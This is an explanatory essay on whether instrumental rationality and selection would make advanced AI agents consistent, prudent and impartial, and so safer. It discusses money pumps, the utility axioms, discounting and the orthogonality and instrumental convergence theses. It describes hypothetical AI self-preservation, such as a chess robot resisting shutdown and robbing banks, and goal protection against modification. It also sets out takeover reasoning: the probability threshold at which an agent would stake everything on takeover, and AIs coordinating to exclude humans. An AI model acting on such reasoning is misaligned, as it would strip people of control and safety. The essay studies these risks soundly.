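# Would instrumental rationality make advanced AI agents prudent and impartial, and would that make them safer for humans?

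## The question and the argument in four steps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The definition leaves the ends open, so a competent burglar and a competent nurse both qualify. The idea matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because developers are building AI agents, which are programs that act in the world to achieve a goal. An agent that chooses its means badly is of little use, so advanced AI agents will probably be highly instrumentally rational.

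Some writers argue that the need to succeed in the real world pushes an agent towards consistency, then towards care for its own future, then towards concern for others, until a very capable AI has little reason to harm people. Others accept part of this but deny that it would protect anyone. The better-known view in the field is that the same pressures give an AI reason to treat humans as a risk and remove them.

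### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The standard example of a strange final goal is that of the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but specified the goal badly. The machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no ill will, but they matter to its goal only as raw material.

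Agents rarely know what an action will bring, so economists rate actions by their expected utility. They give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants it. They then multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can have 40 paperclips for certain, or toss a coin for 100 paperclips or none. If every paperclip is worth the same to it, the certain option has a utility of 40 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so it tosses the coin.

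But the theory doesn't require the hundredth paperclip to be worth as much as the first. Another agent's utility might be the square root of the number of paperclips. For that agent, the sure thing has a utility of about 6.3 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it keeps its 40. Both agents maximise expected utility correctly, and they choose differently because they want slightly different things.

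### Prudence, and impartiality between whom

Prudence has two parts, temporal neutrality and caution, and arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for both. Temporal neutrality means giving equal weight to every time in one's own future. A temporally neutral maximiser offered 10 paperclips today or 12 next year, with nothing else at stake, waits for the 12. Caution means giving up some expected gain to avoid a large or irreversible loss. The square-root agent is cautious about paperclips, since it gives up 10 of them on average to avoid an even chance of having none.

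"Prudence" here means temporal neutrality and caution together. An agent can have one without the other. A maximiser may give the year 3000 the same weight as tomorrow and still stake everything on a coin toss. Someone who cares only about this week may guard this week's money carefully.

Impartiality means giving the interests or goals of others the same weight as one's own, and everything depends on who the others are. Temporal neutrality is already a kind of impartiality, between times in one life. Software adds another kind, because an AI can have exact copies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that agents able to duplicate themselves and swap memories and skills might operate more like a "functional soup" than like a society of separate persons. What they would have reason to preserve is the goal, and any particular machine that carries it would matter much less.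 A thousand copies of the paperclip maximiser could treat one another with perfect fairness, each accepting its own deletion whenever that meant more paperclips, and still give humans no weight at all. (Even the fairness may have limits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects copies to go on protecting themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.)

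Impartiality towards agents with different goals is a bigger step, and it too may not extend to humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AIs could coordinate among themselves and leave people out, for instance by building a single successor to represent their combined goals. Such an agreement could be fair to every AI that made it even though humans had no part in it.

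### The four steps

The optimistic argument, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. Selection by outcomes produces consistency.
2. Consistency produces prudence.
3. Prudence produces impartiality.
4. Prudent or impartial agents have little incentive to undermine humans.

"Selection by outcomes" means any process that removes, changes or makes fewer copies of agents that do badly in the world. Markets do this to firms, and evolution does it to animals. "Consistency" means having preferences and plans that do not conflict, either at one time or over time. To "undermine" humans is to deceive, disempower or kill them in pursuit of a goal.

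No single writer defends the whole argument, and the support for each step comes from a different source. For step 1, Omohundro (2009), in the conference talk transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles indefinitely, using up time and energy without becoming better off by his own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection gradually remove them, but only the ones that someone is currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for the others too, and would eventually become an agent that maximises expected utility. Bostrom is less sure that the pressure to remove these weaknesses is general, since an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by remaining somewhat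 incoherent.

Step 2 looks natural if one thinks about plans. An agent that builds a factory this year, knowing that next year it will lose interest and tear the factory down, undermines its own plan, and steady concern for the future would prevent this. Caution is harder to derive from consistency, because the maximiser that tosses the coin is already consistent. It would keep tossing until it had nothing left to stake. If anything makes such an agent cautious, it may be direct selection, because agents that keep betting everything tend to disappear.

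The third step has precedents in moral philosophy. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit tried to extend people's concern for their future selves to other people. The philosopher Steve Petersen comes closest to the full four-step argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), by applying this idea to machines that must learn their goals.

The argument can reach step 4 in two ways. An agent that is impartial towards humans gives their interests weight, so it has a direct reason not to harm them. An agent that is merely prudent can behave the same way while caring about nobody, so the argument can skip step 3. Suppose the sure 40 paperclips are the proceeds of peaceful trade with people, and the coin toss is an attempt at takeover, in which an AI either gains power that humans can no longer contest or fails and is switched off for good. The square-root agent trades. Alexey Turchin makes this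 sort of appeal in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to AI systems themselves, which advises them against irreversible changes because they may come to regret them. Omohundro mentions a related possibility, that "criminal" systems might agree to write law-abiding terms into their own goals to avoid incarceration.

With the shortcut, human safety still depends on the AI's chance of a successful takeover. If trade yields 40 paperclips and a successful takeover yields 100, an agent that values every paperclip equally will attempt takeover once its chance of success passes 40%. The square-root agent waits until its chance passes about 63%. Caution therefore raises the threshold, but an AI that grows strong enough will still pass it. An agent that had come to care about people as it cares about itself, as in step 3, would not need to base its decision on these odds. That makes step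 3 the most valuable step in the argument, but on its face it is also the least likely to hold.

### The opposing view: drives, orthogonality and convergence

Omohundro made the usual case for step 1 and also wrote the founding text of the opposing view. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may well do harm. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

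Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It would resist being unplugged, because it could then win no more games, and if the roboticist persisted, it would have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It would also resist being taught checkers, because it would then play less chess. More computing power and money would help its chess, so it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks. The robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", even though nobody had programmed it to. Omohundro did not expect rationality alone to make such machines safe. He proposed building in cooperative goals and surrounding the machines with laws and enforcement, as societies already do with human sociopaths.

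Bostrom turned this line of thought into two theses. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A superintelligence might value human welfare, or it might value nothing except calculating the decimals of pi, and Bostrom thinks the pi calculator is probably easier to build. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. It excludes goals too complex for any agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be stupid.

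The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Armstrong explicitly does not argue that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. The optimistic argument is about which agents survive selection and how selection changes them. Its defenders can therefore accept that a reckless, ruthless superintelligence could exist and still hold that the world would rarely produce one. Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is harder to reconcile with the optimistic argument.

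The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such means. The paperclip maximiser has reason to preserve itself, because it can make more paperclips if it continues to exist, and to keep its final goal intact, because a successor with the goal of making staples would make fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help it make more. Bostrom avoids calling these "drives" because an agent can pursue such means without feeling an urge to, as most people do when they file tax returns.

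A modest goal does not remove the problem. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to check, and recheck, that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has reason to stop. This should worry anyone who relies on step 4, because the agent is behaving very carefully. Caution about losing what it has can give an agent reason to keep peace with humans, but equally to stockpile, build defences, and dispose of anybody who might interfere. Temporal neutrality can also make an agent either safer or more dangerous, since an agent that cares about the far future as much as the present has more to gain from securing resources now.

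Bostrom anticipates the hope behind step 4 and rejects it as a basis for safety. People might arrange matters so that the best way for an AI to calculate pi is to promote human welfare. But if the AI later expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it will destroy humanity. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes the same point with chess programs. A strong program usually protects its pawns, so an observer might conclude that it values them, but it will give one up when doing so leads to checkmate. Arbital applies the same reasoning to property rights. An AI that maximizes paperclips may get more of them by trading with people than by doing nothing, but it would choose to trade only if it also expected more from trading than from taking everything.

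According to the entry, convergence also holds only for most goals by default, and designers could deliberately build an exception. The framework has sympathetic critics, including Häggström (2018) in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. Both camps start from an agent that is very good at achieving its goals, but they disagree about whether it would achieve them better with humans or without them.

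### A different claim: that AI would discover morality

This argument differs from the similar hope that a very intelligent system would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. That would happen only if moral truths exist, intelligence is enough to find them, and knowing them gives the system a motive to act. The four steps require none of these premises, so a paperclip maximiser could be prudent and leave people alone without having any opinions about ethics.

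In his 2003 paper, Bostrom conceded that if ethics is something one can get right by reasoning, a superintelligence would reason about it better than people do, but he added that its designers would still determine its original motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he appeals to David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. His argument does not depend on Hume being right, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs, or have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

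One position lies between the two hopes. Armstrong reports that the researcher A. Kornai starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being in order to be consistent. If Gewirth were right, step 1 would lead directly to impartiality, and prudence would be unnecessary. Many philosophers take a narrower view of rationality. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, notes the common suggestion that rational action is simply instrumentally rational action, which would mean it is not always rational to be moral. People could build AIs that listen to moral argument, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommends, but the four steps are a prediction about what happens to capable agents whether or not anyone designs them to be good.

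### Which case tests which step

Seven arguments and one body of evidence test the four steps. The case of an agent that a trader can drain of money tests step 1. For step 2, the case of a person who ignores future Tuesdays tests whether consistency brings temporal neutrality, and the case of a gambler who must not go broke tests whether selection brings caution. The case of a machine that must learn its goals tests step 3, the move from prudence to impartiality. Competition among many agents tests whether selection can produce cooperation without that move. The case of an AI that suspects a stronger agent may be watching it and the choice between compromise and takeover both test step 4. The behaviour of current AI systems bears on all four steps.

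## The agent that can be drained of money: does exploitation force consistency?

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to exchange anything for something it likes better. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers C for A, and the agent pays 1 unit to make the exchange. The trader then offers B for C, then A for B, and collects 1 unit each time. The agent now holds A again, with 7 units left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the agent has no money left.

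Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities, has the same kind of preferences but burns fuel instead of paying a trader. Money pumps are the usual support for step 1, the claim that selection by outcomes produces consistency. They are attractive because the agent loses by its own standards, so the argument doesn't depend on any view about which goals are good. But it works only if inconsistent agents can't avoid such losses, and if the losses happen often enough for selection to act on them.

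### The four axioms and their pumps

Economists usually measure consistency against four axioms associated with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms cover preferences over both certain outcomes and gambles.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
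- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities. Both paperclip makers described earlier, the one that tosses the coin and the square-root agent that keeps its 40, satisfy the axioms, so no trader can pump money out of either.

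The three swaps above exploit a failure of transitivity, but a trader can also exploit a failure of independence. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, yet prefer a ticket that gives him coffee if a coin lands heads to a ticket that gives him tea if it lands heads. He holds the tea ticket and pays a trader a penny to exchange it for the coffee ticket. If the coin lands heads, he gets coffee and pays a second penny to exchange it for tea. He ends up with what his first ticket would have given him, tea on heads and nothing on tails, but he is two pennies poorer on heads and one penny poorer on tails.

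Failures of completeness are harder to spot, because an agent that cannot rank two options still has to pick one. *There are no coherence theorems*, posted in 2023 by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as EJT, gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader might get her to swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She would then have the egg she started with and a dollar less.

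Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent will never accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance, and so on for ever smaller chances. The agent gets some protection for each penny, so it has not locked in a loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales also imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler could promise it infinite value in return for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere. An AI designed to treat some catastrophe as never worth risking would therefore violate the continuity axiom, but apparently traders could not exploit it for doing so.

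### Would capable AI avoid exploitation?

Bales breaks the argument about AI into three premises. The first is that money pumps justify all four axioms. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable. Together, these two premises imply that such an AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this would help people predict what the AI will do. Bales rejects all three, although he thinks a weaker claim survives in each case.

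The first premise fails because there is no money pump for continuity, but this is a limited problem, since modellers can do without continuity or assume it for convenience. The second premise matters more because it concerns selection. The argument for it is that developers will work hard to make AI capable, will keep and improve the best systems while dropping the rest, and will use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this work should tend to remove exploitable systems.

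Competition hasn't had that effect on companies, though. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Bales describes a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can be consistent, but the board as a whole has the same circular preferences as the agent that lost its money. Democracies can also have circular preferences as governments change. If these institutions survive harsh competition, either such inconsistencies do little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

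The analogy is limited because a board makes few decisions, and its members would probably notice if they had bought the same building three times. An AI agent that made thousands of small trades a day without review would be much easier to exploit.

It also isn't obvious that more intelligent agents are less exploitable. Bales cites evidence that humans violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals at least approximately satisfy them. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes and forms preferences about them, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. He doesn't regard this as decisive, but it counts against assuming that consistency rises with capability.

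### Who would run the pump?

An agent with inconsistent preferences loses nothing to a money pump unless someone runs it. The exploiter has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them, and own the right goods. For example, if an AI has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

Inconsistent preferences can sometimes harm an agent even without a trader to exploit them. One commenter on Thornley's post described an agent with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it found all three in one room, it might walk between them forever. But this gives the agent reason to fix only the inconsistencies that its surroundings are likely to expose. An intelligent adversary could search for the others, and an AI may be more vulnerable to this than a person because the adversary might obtain its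 source code.

However, an adversary has easier ways to exploit an AI. As Bales observes, fraudsters lie, employers use economic power, nations make threats, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than others do. None of these methods requires inconsistent preferences, so an AI could satisfy every axiom and still lose its money to a competent liar. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve the AI's financial reasoning than to remove its last inconsistency.

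Full consistency also has drawbacks, because working out the expected utility of every action is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Approximations require less computation, but they still use resources.

An AI with inconsistent preferences might reasonably choose not to fix them in a successor it builds. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it makes the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor is spending money to make things worse.

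So avoiding actual losses doesn't require consistency in all possible choices. Bales concludes more modestly that development will push AI towards approximate consistency, especially in situations it meets often and those where exploitation is a serious risk. This is believable, and researchers can partly check it by measuring how consistent language models already are. But it is weaker than the claim the optimistic argument relies on. An opportunity for takeover is very different from routine trade, and selection will have had little chance to shape how an AI behaves in one. An AI might have consistent preferences about prices after years of trading but still have unsettled preferences about power.

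The third premise, that expected utility helps with prediction, has a different problem: an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and considered each worth a penny. On that description, its preferences are consistent. An observer can construct a suitable description for any other behaviour by assigning positive utility to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else.

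The theory therefore rules something out only when combined with assumptions about what the agent could want. Bales mentions an agent that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on the time, place or number of games. Like Omohundro's chess robot, this agent plausibly has reason to survive and acquire resources. But most of that prediction comes from the assumption about its goal, since an agent that wanted to win a single game and then stop could be just as consistent.

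### Agents that cannot rank everything

Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that any agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves that such agents are liable to choose dominated strategies.

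Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility, but it does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, the equivalent of money pumps for beliefs, do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money pump arguments, whose assumptions can be denied.

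Thornley denies one of the assumptions behind the money pump for completeness. Suppose an agent follows a policy of never choosing an option that it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. The person who gave up the egg for the album will then refuse to give up the album for the egg minus a dollar. She keeps the album, which she doesn't consider worse than the egg, and so avoids the loss. Her preferences are still incomplete, so she is not an expected utility maximiser.

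Thornley argues that the policy won't force her to act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. Suppose she has turned down the egg and now has two options. The policy forbids the first because it is worse than the egg, so she must take the second. This goes against her preferences only if the second is worse than the first. But then, because her strict preferences are transitive, the second is also worse than the egg, and she would have kept the egg if she had foreseen both options.

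The researcher John Wentworth had proposed a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. That also stops the pump, because she never gives up the egg. But if the second trade would have brought her the egg plus a dollar, she misses out on the dollar by refusing the first trade, so she has still followed a dominated strategy.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends the axioms with money pumps, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. On his view, once the egg is gone, it's irrelevant that she could have kept it, so taking the egg minus a dollar cannot be a mistake. The mistake must then lie in the first trade, and from there he builds a pump that forces agents with incomplete preferences to lose. Thornley replies that the question about AI is what such systems will do. An AI could keep a record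 of the options it has turned down and act on that record.

Several commenters on the post disliked its title, since the theorems clearly exist and bear on consistency. One offered to supply the missing theorem with a scheme that charges agents with circular preferences a penny a trade and, when an agent can't rank two goods, swaps them in whichever direction keeps the money pump going. Thornley answers that an agent following his policy would refuse the swap that completed the pump.

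A better objection combines a gap with ordinary preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C. It will then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, ending with A minus two pennies when it could have had A for nothing. Thornley replies that an agent that foresaw these trades would take A at the start. But he adds that he is now less convinced that we can assume such foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do, and that without it this pump seems to work. The policy could still stop the pump, but only by making the agent refuse trades it wanted to make. This concession matters more than the dispute over the word "theorem", because nobody in a real market announces the whole series of offers in advance.

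Other commenters argued that the gaps would become invisible, because an agent that sticks to its past choices acts as if it had preferred them all along. Thornley partly agrees. Once the agent has taken the egg over the album, it must act as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. It can still lack a preference between the egg and the album plus a dollar, so a smaller gap remains. After enough choices of enough kinds, the agent would act as if its preferences were complete, but that could take a very long time or never happen. Bales, who is interested only in modelling behaviour, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

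Thornley has shown that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid certain losses, but there is little discussion on either side of whether powerful AI systems would have many gaps. One commenter suggested that ranking everything might take too much computation, that an AI might copy humans' incomplete preferences, or that developers might train it to fall back on a default in unfamiliar situations. Another thought that an AI that could reflect would think harder about the egg and the album until it had a preference, at least when the stakes were high.

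The answer matters for safety because writers who use coherence arguments typically infer that an expected utility maximiser will seek power and resist being shut down. One commenter therefore saw agents with gaps as a possible route to corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. On that view, pressure towards full consistency would remove a safeguard. This is awkward for the optimistic argument, which depends on the same pressure to get past step 1.

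### The coherent Caligula

Even if exploitation did force AI systems to become fully consistent, their goals could still be terrible. Moral philosophers have debated this problem in response to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that the basic principles of morality are built into being an agent. If she is right, someone who acts immorally violates a standard that he cannot give up while he continues to act. Allan Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, objected with the case of an ideally coherent Caligula.

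The objection applies to constructivism, the family of views on which an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that if Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, and all his judgements fit together, then constructivism seems to imply that he has this reason. Most people find this hard to accept. A defender of Korsgaard would have to show that Caligula's judgements cannot all fit together.

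The four axioms do not rule out cruelty. Suppose Caligula wants as much suffering as possible and assigns one unit of utility to each victim. He can compare any two options by counting victims. He prefers a coin toss between 300 victims and none to 100 for certain, because the toss has an expected utility of 150. His preferences are never circular, so a trader who tried to pump money out of him would fail. He would probably be careful with his money, since he could use it to harm more people.

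Making Caligula more consistent could even make him worse. Another constructivist, Sharon Street, holds that when two of a person's judgements conflict, the more deeply held one takes precedence. Her example is someone who wants a bowl of chili and a long life, but is allergic to the nuts in the chili. The wish for a long life and many of the person's other aims support each other, so the person should give up the chili. Now suppose that Caligula occasionally feels that he ought to spare somebody. If cruelty is part of everything else he values, then by Street's rule he should ignore the pity.

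The axioms also leave open when Caligula wants the suffering to happen. He could rank his options just as consistently if he cared only about this year's victims as if he planned for the next thousand years.

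## The person who ignores future Tuesdays: does consistency require care for one's future?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares equally about the pleasures and pains of every part of his future, except Tuesdays. He minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anybody else while it is happening, but he never minds the pains of future Tuesdays. Offered a painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has no false beliefs about how much the operation will hurt, or about anything else. Parfit called this Future Tuesday Indifference and thought it irrational.

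The man who ignores future Tuesdays matters to step 2, the claim that consistency produces prudence. He lacks temporal neutrality, which is half of prudence. If he is also necessarily inconsistent, then the pressures that remove inconsistency should remove his indifference to future Tuesdays, and they might remove more ordinary kinds of short-sightedness too.

As Parfit describes him, the man is inconsistent, and a trader could profit from it. Suppose that the operation would cause 80 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, and that he will pay 1 unit of money to avoid 10 units of pain. He starts with the Wednesday appointment. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays the trader 1 unit to move the operation to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he does care about the 80 units of pain he faces, so he pays another unit to move the operation back, which leaves him with his original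 appointment and 2 fewer units of money.

### Hortense and Indy

Sharon Street examined such people more closely in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". In Petersen's retelling, one of them is Hortense, who books painful surgery on Tuesdays because it saves her a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel. To make sure the surgery happens, she must plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. Street calls her "a person at war with herself". Hortense could instead pay for the anaesthetic, and would then act much like someone who cared about Tuesdays all along.

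Foresight would help the man with the trader in the same way. If he realises on Monday that he will pay to undo the change, he has no reason to pay for it. But foresight is a fragile substitute for caring. Hortense pays for the anaesthetic only because her Tuesday self can resist, and if thugs became cheap and reliable she would hire them. Her consideration for her Tuesday self depends on how much trouble it can cause, and a merely prudent AI would treat people in roughly the same way.

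Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, observes that when preferences change this deeply, it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. That makes it hard to tell whether Hortense is irrational or Monday's agent is simply wronging Tuesday's. A cleaner case would be someone whose indifference doesn't change, so that on Tuesday he still doesn't mind Tuesday's pain.

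Street defends an agent of this kind, named Indy. Through an accident of evolution, he has a regular psychological cycle in which he feels detached from pain during certain periods that happen to fall on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the same detachment when he anticipates or remembers those periods. His Monday and Tuesday selves agree about the operation, so neither needs to plot against the other. Street argues that Indy seems less clearly irrational once we imagine him vividly, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way.

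Chappell replies that Indy's case is different from Parfit's. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He cares about whether pain will make him suffer, which is an ordinary concern, and uses the day of the week only to predict when it won't. Parfit's puzzle requires someone whose mind works the same way all week and who discounts Tuesday's suffering because it falls on a Tuesday.

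Chappell proposes a test of whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays or just detaches himself from it. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Picking Tuesday would mean he really is indifferent, and Chappell concludes that this still seems irrational.

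That may be right, but it rests on an intuition about what is worth caring about, and the genuine form of this indifference is still consistent. A man who gives Tuesday's pain no weight on any day, including Tuesday itself, never reverses a choice, so the trader has little opportunity to exploit him. He would pay once to move his operation to Tuesday and then refuse to pay to move it back. He also wouldn't necessarily be careless in ways that competitors could punish. If an injury on Tuesday would still hurt on Wednesday, he would avoid it because of Wednesday's pain.

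Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis against the objection that a very intelligent agent might be unable to hold irrational final goals, as those of Parfit's man may be. He takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. He thinks the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", which is roughly all that the thesis means by intelligence, while remaining insensitive to some objective reason to care about Tuesdays. Bostrom also warns that a system can fall short of such standards and still be very powerful. His reply fits Chappell's uniform agent exactly but fits Hortense less well, and Petersen uses her to argue that by Bostrom's own principles she is instrumentally irrational.

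### Preference reversal and steady neglect

Nobody seems likely to build an AI that ignores future Tuesdays. Discounting, or giving benefits less weight the later they come, is far more common, and it can be consistent or inconsistent.

Suppose an agent values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1+D), and it can have either 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 11. On day 0, the 100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the 120 is worth 120/12, or 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 120. On day 6 both rewards are worth 20, and after that the agent prefers the 100. By day 10, the 100 is worth its full 100 and the 120 is worth 60, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 100. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. A person who resolves every evening to get up early, then sleeps in, shows a similar pattern.

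This agent can be exploited in the same way as Parfit's man. Suppose it holds a ticket for the 100. On day 0 it will pay 0.5 to exchange the ticket for one worth 120 on day 11, since it values the improvement at about 0.9. On day 10 it will pay 30 to change back, because that leaves it with 70 immediately, and it values the 120 a day later at only 60. It then has its original ticket again but has lost 30.5.

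Suppose an agent halves a reward's value for each day of delay, so that a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A × 0.5^D. From day 0, the 100 is worth about 0.098 and the 120 about 0.059. Both values are tiny, but the 100 is worth more, and the ratio between them stays the same as the days pass.

| How the agent discounts | Seen from | 100 on day 10 | 120 on day 11 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
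| A/(1+D) | day 0 | 9.1 | 10 | 120 |
| A/(1+D) | day 10 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Halves each day | day 0 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 100 |
| Halves each day | day 10 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The halving agent never reverses its preferences, so the trader can't use the trick on it, but this consistency doesn't protect its future. Thirty halvings divide a value by more than a billion, so the agent would accept a loss of a billion units next month for one unit today. It may well regret the bargain when the loss arrives, but by then it can't undo it, and it never abandoned a plan.

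So an agent can be consistent over time without being temporally neutral. Consistency requires the agent's earlier and later selves to agree on how to trade one day against another, and they can agree to neglect certain days. The first half of step 2 therefore fails if it is a claim about what consistency implies.

Selection by outcomes might still favour patience directly, rather than through consistency, but only enough patience to take the returns on offer. Suppose anyone can put money into an investment that grows by 10% a day. A temporally neutral agent leaves 1 unit there for 30 days and collects about 17. The halving agent spends its unit immediately, because it would wait only if money more than doubled overnight. If money buys more computers and more copies, patient agents will soon own nearly everything. But an agent whose concern shrinks by 5% for each day of delay would invest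 just as eagerly as the neutral one, since its money grows faster than its concern shrinks. The two would earn the same returns, so selection in this market would not favour one over the other, even though the second gives an event 100 days away less than 1% of the weight it gives to one today.

A perfectly neutral agent can also behave impatiently. If an AI's operators switch it off for good with a probability of one half each night, its chance of still running on day 10 is 1 in 1,024. If it can use a reward only while it is running, it will choose between the two rewards exactly as the halving agent does. An observer who saw only its choices might conclude that it didn't care about the future, and would be badly surprised by its behaviour if the operators removed the nightly risk of shutdown.

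### Do agents protect the goals they have?

Consistency might also lead an agent to care about the future because it tries to preserve its goals. The paperclip maximiser protects its goal because a successor that pursued staples instead would not keep making paperclips. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It doesn't extend to subgoals, which a sensible agent often drops as it learns more.

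Bostrom expects an agent's final goals to stay fixed, with some exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify that it has done so, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. It might change its goals because it has a goal about them, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of resources to store and will almost never make a difference. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds a bias towards preserving desires, even among agents whose desires are random.

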